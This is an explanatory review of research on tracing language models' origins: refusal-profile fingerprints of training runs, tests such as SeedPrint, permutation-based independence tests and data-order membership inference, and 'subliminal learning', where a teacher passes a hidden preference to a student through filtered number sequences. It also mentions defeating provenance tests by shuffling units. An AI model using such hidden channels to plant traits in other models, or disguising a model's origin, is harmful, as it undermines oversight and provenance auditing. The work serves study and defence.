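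A model's ordinary text can reveal a lot about its training data but little about its run. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier that learned to distinguish three web datasets. It identified the right dataset for 89.15 per cent of the texts generated by language models trained on those datasets, compared with 89.76 per cent of the original texts. An observer trying to identify the run would do better to use the model's refusals, though these reveal less about the data.

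### The run and not the seed

To find out whether the fingerprint comes from the seed, Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice in full with its original seed. Both repeats had the same starting weights and data order as the original but ran on different hardware. Each of the three runs was post-trained four times, and the average correlation between the runs was 0.844. For that recipe, the average was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 within a run, so repeating the seed closed only about 18 per cent of the gap between those two averages.

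Hardware rounding is enough to explain this. In short test runs with the same seed, nearly all the groups of weights differed slightly after the first training step. By the end of the first full repeat, the weights were 94 per cent as far from the original's as they would have been with a different seed. Post-training is far more stable. When Chang and colleagues post-trained the same base models again with the same seeds but divided the work among processors differently, the new profiles correlated with the originals at 0.9999.

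They also trained two runs that each took the initialization of one released run and the data order of another.

| What the two pretraining runs share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Initialization only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither | 0.823 |

Sharing one of the two made no detectable difference. A small effect could still exist, because the comparison involves only four base models and the differences from the last row have leave-one-out standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05. The small advantage of repeating the whole seed is also uncertain, since on harmless prompts same-seed runs were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

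The fingerprint is thus specific to one training run, including its rounding errors, so someone who knows a model's recipe and seed can't reproduce its profile by training it again. Other tests can still detect a shared initialization in a network's internal activations.

Sharing a data order made the models' vocabulary more alike but had no such visible effect on their refusals. A text classifier based on word counts separated runs less well when they shared a data order (38.0 per cent) than when they shared only the recipe (44.5 per cent).

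### Which requests a model refuses, and how many

Correlation does not measure how often a model refuses overall, so Chang and colleagues analysed the average refusal rate separately. Here the recipe mattered much more, explaining 49 per cent of the variance between models. The pretraining run within the recipe explained 32 per cent, and the order of the post-training examples explained the remaining 19 per cent.

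The first figure is uncertain because it comes from only 25 recipes, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 12 to 70 per cent. It also depends on the judge. With a second automatic judge, the figures were 23 per cent for the recipe and 49 per cent for the run. Both matter, but it is unclear which matters more.

Differences between runs are large enough to mislead anyone who compares two recipes using one model of each. Chang and colleagues checked every such comparison against the averages of all six models per recipe, and in 23.4 per cent of them the two recipes came out in the opposite order to their averages.

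### After different safety training

All these models learned to refuse from the same examples, so Chang and colleagues tested whether the fingerprint survives a change in them. They replaced the safety examples, about 13 per cent of the data in the first stage of post-training, with examples from other public collections and left everything else as it was. The pattern hardly changed among models with the new safety data. For the main recipe, the correlation was 0.966 within a run and 0.788 between runs.

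The fingerprint was much weaker when one model was trained on the old safety data and the other on the new. Such pairs still correlated more if they came from the same pretraining run (0.558) than if they came from different runs (0.470). But models from different runs that shared their safety data correlated at 0.814, so new safety data changed the profile more than a new pretraining run did.

That trace was still enough to identify the run that produced each of the 12 models tested, but the margins were small. The average uncorrected correlation was 0.530 for the right run and 0.501 for the closest wrong run, and in one case the margin was 0.001. Matching succeeded 87 per cent of the time with 1,000 random prompts, but only 14 per cent of the time with 50. The closest wrong run never used the same recipe as the model, which is further evidence that these profiles carry little information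 about the recipe.

Most of the loss came from 2,000 prompts whose source had also supplied many of the replaced examples. On those prompts, models from the same run correlated at 0.390 across the change, compared with 0.821 on the other 1,212. An observer might therefore recognise a run better using prompts unlike anything in the safety data, though Chang and colleagues noticed this split only after seeing the results. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that fine-tuning can also modify text fingerprints.

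The study changed only the safety data from the original post-training. All the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning stage, followed by training on preferences between pairs of answers. An entirely different post-training method, or a long later round of fine-tuning for another purpose, could weaken the fingerprint further.

### Whether refusal fingerprints fade too

The length of training can't explain why Suzuki and colleagues' classifiers struggled while the refusal profiles worked perfectly, because the billion-parameter models in their table and those in the refusal study all trained on 100 billion tokens. The fading that Suzuki and colleagues observed might otherwise suggest that a refusal fingerprint is a sign of unfinished training.

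The amount of evidence explains part of the contrast, since the text classifiers classified one text at a time and the profiles combined at least 1,000 answers. The kind of evidence probably matters too. A continuation of a web page consists largely of common words, and runs come to agree on those because they appear constantly in training. Whether to refuse a borderline request depends on a rule that few training examples test. Similarly, the BERT models agreed on familiar sentence pairs but disagreed on HANS. More training text of the same kind might make two runs' vocabulary more similar without making their refusals more similar.

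That is a guess, because nobody has measured refusal profiles in repeated runs of a trillion tokens. Chang and colleagues did vary model size. The difference between the within-run and between-run correlations was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The difference is somewhat lower at 1 billion, but the smaller models answered most of the prompts, which leaves less variation to compare. Three sizes are also too few to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger. The obvious experiment is to take checkpoints from repeated runs at several points between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens, post-train them all in the same way, and see whether the gap closes.

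## Testing whether two models share a starting point

A refusal profile can identify a training run, but it can't show whether two different runs began from the same weights. Two models may share starting weights because one is a disguised copy of the other, or because a developer trained both from one initialization. Similar answers are poor evidence of a shared start, because unrelated models often agree. Three recent tests instead look for accidental traces of the starting weights or the data order, which unrelated models would not be expected to share.

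### What an untrained transformer already favours

A transformer can favour particular tokens before any training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed thousands of sequences of random tokens to untrained models and recorded the top prediction for the next token. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. If all were equally likely to come first, each would do so about 0.002 per cent of the time. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token came first for 6.35 per cent of the longest sequences. With another seed, a different token came first for 10.2 per cent. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where the favourite token came first only 0.06 to 0.09 per cent of the time and changed with sequence length.

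The main cause is the activation function. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so the outputs of a layer have a positive average whatever the input. If a unit's input is random with mean zero and variance s², its output has a mean of s/√(2π) and a mean square of s²/2. The expected cosine similarity between the layer's outputs for two unrelated inputs is therefore

(s²/2π) / (s²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

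The next set of random weights maps this shared part to a direction that depends on the seed. An activation function that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, such as tanh, gives an expected similarity of zero. Transformers mostly use smoother variants of ReLU, which are also asymmetric.

Attention strengthens the effect. In an untrained model, it roughly averages the representations of all the tokens so far, which preserves what they share and cancels much of the rest. In a simplified model, averaging T tokens after one ReLU layer raises the similarity between two random sequences to T / (T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The similarity is lower in complete transformers because they also carry each token's original representation forward. In a 12-layer transformer, it was 0.46, compared with 0.25 without the attention layers and almost zero with attention alone.

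### SeedPrint

Training changes a model's favourite tokens, but a weak trace of the original bias remains in its final hidden layer. Li and colleagues' test, SeedPrint, looks for this trace in two models:

1. Feed both models the same random vectors in place of token representations, and record the final hidden layer.
2. For each model, average the results over all inputs and list the dimensions with the highest averages.
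3. Keep only the dimensions that appear on both lists.
4. For each of these, measure whether the inputs that produce high values in one model also do so in the other. The measure is Kendall's tau, the share of input pairs that both models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.
5. Compare these correlations with those from two tables of independent random numbers that have gone through the same steps.

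The result is a p-value, the probability of correlations at least this high if the models were unrelated. SeedPrint reports a shared origin when the p-value is below 0.01. To run the test, the investigator must be able to feed vectors into both models and read their internal activity, which in practice means having both models' weights. The investigator doesn't need the training data or the original random weights.

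Li and colleagues trained four 12-layer LLaMA-style models from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens of the same text in the same order. They then compared trained models with untrained ones.

| Seed of untrained model | Seed of trained model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 123 | 123 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1000 | 1000 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2000 | 2000 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 123 | 1000 | 0.385 |
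| 1000 | 2000 | 0.035 |
| 42 | 123 | 0.426 |
| 2000 | 42 | 0.388 |

All four matching pairs fall below the threshold and all four mismatched pairs stay above it. The lowest mismatched p-value, 0.035, is not unusual, since four tests of unrelated models would produce one that low about 13 per cent of the time. Training on the same data in the same order did not make models with different starting points test as related.

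These comparisons each include an untrained model, so they don't show whether SeedPrint would recognise two trained models that share only their random starting weights. Other experiments compared trained models, but the related models shared earlier training as well as their starting weights. For example, Li and colleagues took the trained model with seed 1000 and trained it further on computer code. SeedPrint linked the result to its parent with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁹, compared with 0.83 for a model with another seed that had trained on the same code.

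The trace also weakens with further training. Comparing WizardMath, a version of Llama 2 7B trained on another 1.8 billion tokens, with the original gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. For Code Llama, trained on 500 billion more tokens, the p-value was 0.002. Because SeedPrint compares dimensions by position, someone could also reorder the hidden dimensions throughout a network to hide its origin, so that its favoured dimensions no longer line up with the original's.

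### Turning permutation symmetry into evidence

Permutation symmetry makes it hard to compare weights directly, but it also provides a way to test for a shared origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, start from the fact that the order of a layer's units is an accident of initialization:

1. The starting weights of all the units in a layer come from the same distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely.
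2. Ordinary training rules treat all units alike. If the units had started in another order, training would have produced the same network with its units in that other order.
3. Every order of the trained network's units was therefore equally likely too. If a second model is unrelated, the actual order should be no more similar to it than a shuffled one.

Statisticians call the original and its shuffled copies exchangeable, meaning that nothing about their joint distribution depends on which one is the original. To run the test, an investigator makes T shuffled copies of the first model and measures how close each is to the second, for example by the distance between their weights. Then, leaving aside ties,

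p = (1 + number of shuffled copies closer than the original) / (T + 1)

If the first model is closer to the second than all 99 of its shuffled copies are, p is 0.01. When the models are unrelated, the first model is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first exactly 1 per cent of the time. This holds whatever data the models trained on, even if the supplier of the second model can't be trusted. It does assume that training treated the first model's units alike, which would be false if, for example, each unit's learning rate depended on its position.

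Getting very small p-values would require an enormous number of shuffled copies, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test. It pairs the units of the two models by similarity, as weight matching does, and checks whether units tend to pair with the unit in the same position. With four units, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4 gives a rank correlation of 1, while 3, 1, 4, 2 gives 0. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is in random order and the correlation has a known distribution. Researchers can combine the results from different layers into a single p-value.

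Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. In 69 of these pairs, the models had a common ancestor or one came from the other, and the faster tests gave negligible p-values for all 69. They even detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens after the two separated. In the paper's examples of unrelated pairs that include Llama 2, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The related models all shared a trained base model, which is a much stronger connection than a shared set of random weights.

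### When someone has shuffled the units

Anyone can defeat these tests by shuffling a copied model's units, so Zhu and colleagues designed another test for models whose hidden units each have two sets of incoming weights, as in Llama. Each unit multiplies the signals from its two sets, so shuffling the units must reorder both sets in the same way. The test pairs the two models' units once by the first signal and once by the second. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, the two pairings agree even though the units are no longer in their original order.

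This version of the test can compare models of different sizes and find the parts they share. Zhu and colleagues used it to trace layers of Llama 3.2 3B back to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta made them from. The test still detected a copied model after they replaced any one of these layers with a new layer trained from scratch to imitate it.

However, the result is no longer an exact p-value, because two unrelated runs might learn similar units, and both signals could then lead to the same pairing. On the 141 unrelated pairs of Llama-style models, the scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. But those models were mostly trained with different recipes, so two runs of the same recipe would be a harder test.

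Zhu and colleagues trained such a pair, two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters and different initializations and data orders. The scores were 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.03 after 18 billion. None of these is strong evidence of a shared origin, and a single pair can't establish a trend, but the steady fall is a reason to repeat the check on much longer runs. The exact tests don't have this problem because even if unrelated runs learn the same features, those features would end up in the same positions only by chance.

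### Traces of the data order

The third test needs no access to the suspected copy's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that language models tend to memorize text from late in training better than earlier text. The order of the training text therefore leaves a faint trace in the model, like the traces of erased writing on a parchment, or palimpsest.

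The developer of the original model must know the order of its training text. The developer takes a random sample of passages, measures the probability that the suspected copy assigns to each, and calculates the rank correlation between that probability and the passage's position in training. If the developer shuffled the text at random, an unrelated model should not tend to assign higher probabilities to later passages. This again gives an exact p-value, based on the random order of the data instead of the units.

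The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With n passages, chance produces correlations of around 1/√n. A true correlation of 0.01 is indistinguishable from chance with 10,000 passages, but is ten times the typical chance value with 1 million. Some passages are easier than others for any model to predict. Subtracting the log-probabilities from an unrelated reference model removes much of this variation and cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

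In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small Pythia models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also revealed a probable labelling error, like the mislabelling of the PolyPythias runs. Pythia-2.8B-deduped was supposedly trained on text without duplicates, but it showed a clear trace of the order of the text before duplicates were removed, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

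Testing a model is harder with only the text it generates. One method counts how many short phrases in that text also appear in each batch of the training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text and fell to 0.0003 only with 19 million.

A more sensitive method repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data in different orders, then tests whether the text is unusually probable under the original model compared with the retrained versions. With three existing versions of OLMo 2 7B, which differed in the order of roughly the last 50 billion tokens, 640 tokens of text (only a few paragraphs) gave a median p-value of 0.0014. The results varied widely because the test had just two models to compare with the original. In experiments on very small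 models, the method stopped working once the copy had trained on as little as 1 per cent more data.

Two runs with the same data order should both show the trace even if their initializations differ, so a positive result doesn't prove that two models share any weights. Two runs with the same initialization but different data orders should not both show it. SeedPrint, by contrast, is meant to detect a shared initialization regardless of data order.

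### Passing on a preference through numbers

A fourth approach tests whether one model can influence another through data that seem meaningless. In the original experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything related to the preference, then trained a student model on the remaining numbers. The student also came to prefer owls, but only if both models had started from the same base model. They called this effect subliminal learning.

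They also gave a theorem that explains why a shared start could matter. An approximation for small changes shows the main idea. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and acquiring the preference changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On an input x, their outputs then differ by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

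δ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is a positive number that depends on the step size. The dot product with the teacher's change is

δ · Δ = η ‖J(x)Δ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, however irrelevant, can't move the student against the teacher's change and will usually move it partly in the same direction.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student both compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starting with both weights at zero. The teacher's second weight then rises to 1, so it outputs 1 for the input (0, 1), which stands for a question about owls. The student trains only on the input (1, 1), which stands for a number sequence. The teacher outputs 1 there and the student outputs 0, so the gradient step raises both of the student's weights. This also raises the student's output for the owl question, even though it wasn't trained on that question.

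If the models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the preference, and the same weight may have different effects in each. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, but the theorem doesn't rule out transfer between such models.

### How much transfer depends on a shared start

Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated, under many settings. They trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. They counted a student as a success if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

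| What the teacher's and student's base models share | Successful students (%) | Median rise among successes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: everything | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia-160M: initialization only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-160M: data order only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M: neither | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B: everything | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-1B: initialization only | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-1B: training text only | 48 | 3.4 |
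| OLMo-1B: neither | 37 | 2.5 |

The rise in the animal's probability is relative to a matching control. Preferences also passed between Pythia models of different sizes (in 18 per cent of students) and between Pythia and OLMo models (in 14 per cent).

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point. Among the Pythia pairs that shared neither initialization nor data order, 5,010 students succeeded, while chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. But the effect was usually small, with a median rise of less than one percentage point. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came only after long training that damaged the student's language ability.

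In Pythia, success was more than twice as common when the models shared an initialization. In OLMo, sharing an initialization didn't change the success rate, but sharing the training text raised it somewhat. A large transfer is good evidence that two models are nearly identical, but this method can't reliably detect a shared initialization alone.

Weak transfer isn't good evidence of separate origins either. At early checkpoints of the Pythia models, teachers learned a preference almost perfectly, but little of it transferred to students that were copies of the same checkpoint. Transfer between two models may also be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

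The method of training can remove the advantage of a shared start. In another experiment, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Preferences then passed between models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, the student learned more from the teacher built from a different base model than from one built from its own.

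Part of the explanation is that the probabilities can reveal the preference directly, even when no animal appears in the text. Tang and colleagues tested a variant that compared only the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names. Almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but a reduced effect remained between identical models. This remaining effect may depend on internal details that only the identical models share, although related words could also have carried some of it.

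### Studies that found no transfer between models

Other research supports the original finding that subliminal learning requires a shared base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and then had it answer unrelated questions. They trained a second copy of the model on those answers, and its counting accuracy rose from 27.3 per cent to as much as 59.8 per cent. When they trained a Nemotron model on data from the first Qwen model, its accuracy was 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for a control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues also note that in the original study, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

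Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a teacher's preference acts largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a vector in a similar direction. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so a student from another family shouldn't be able to recover the preference. They tested this indirectly, by adding each model's own direction for a trait to its activity and measuring whether this helped it predict the other model's output. Adding an OLMo model's own directions made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

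In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights, then used copies of the noisy model as both teacher and student. The transfer of the teacher's preference became 1.9 times as strong as without noise in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the numbers carried the preference through meaningful associations, noise should have weakened the transfer. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that teacher and student must share meaningless quirks of their weights, and therefore an initialization. But both copies always had the same noise, so the experiment shows that shared quirks help transfer without showing that they are necessary.

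These results may be compatible with Tang and colleagues'. If only about a fifth of students from unrelated models succeed, and most of those by a point or less, a study with one pair of models and a few settings could easily find no effect. A new skill such as counting letters may also be harder to pass on than a preference for an animal.

Training settings affect whether transfer occurs, even when teacher and student are identical. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that transfer disappears when training adjusts all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones, a common shortcut called LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found transfer only with such shortcuts, and only with optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues obtained it in Pythia-160M without either, though the non-adaptive optimizer needed a much higher learning rate.

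### A shared origin without shared behaviour

A model can keep a trace of its starting point through training without behaving like other models that started from the same point. Zhu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 7B with those of four models derived from it. All four differed more from Llama 2 than the original LLaMA did, even though LLaMA was trained independently. Comparing weights correctly identified the derived models, while comparing outputs wrongly suggested that LLaMA was more closely related to Llama 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues likewise found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it.

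How much the starting weights affect accuracy depends on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and varied the size of the random starting weights by a factor of 25. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest, although every group of runs fitted the training images almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data didn't close the gap. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, the gap was 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned standard recipe it was zero. The experiment didn't test the effect of the seed, but it shows that good training can remove an effect of initialization on accuracy.

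For language models, the evidence is mixed. A shared initialization had no detectable effect on refusals in Chang and colleagues' experiment. It did make subliminal transfer more common in Pythia-160M, but not in OLMo-1B. A shared initialization may therefore affect how two models respond to the same further training more than it affects their current behavior.
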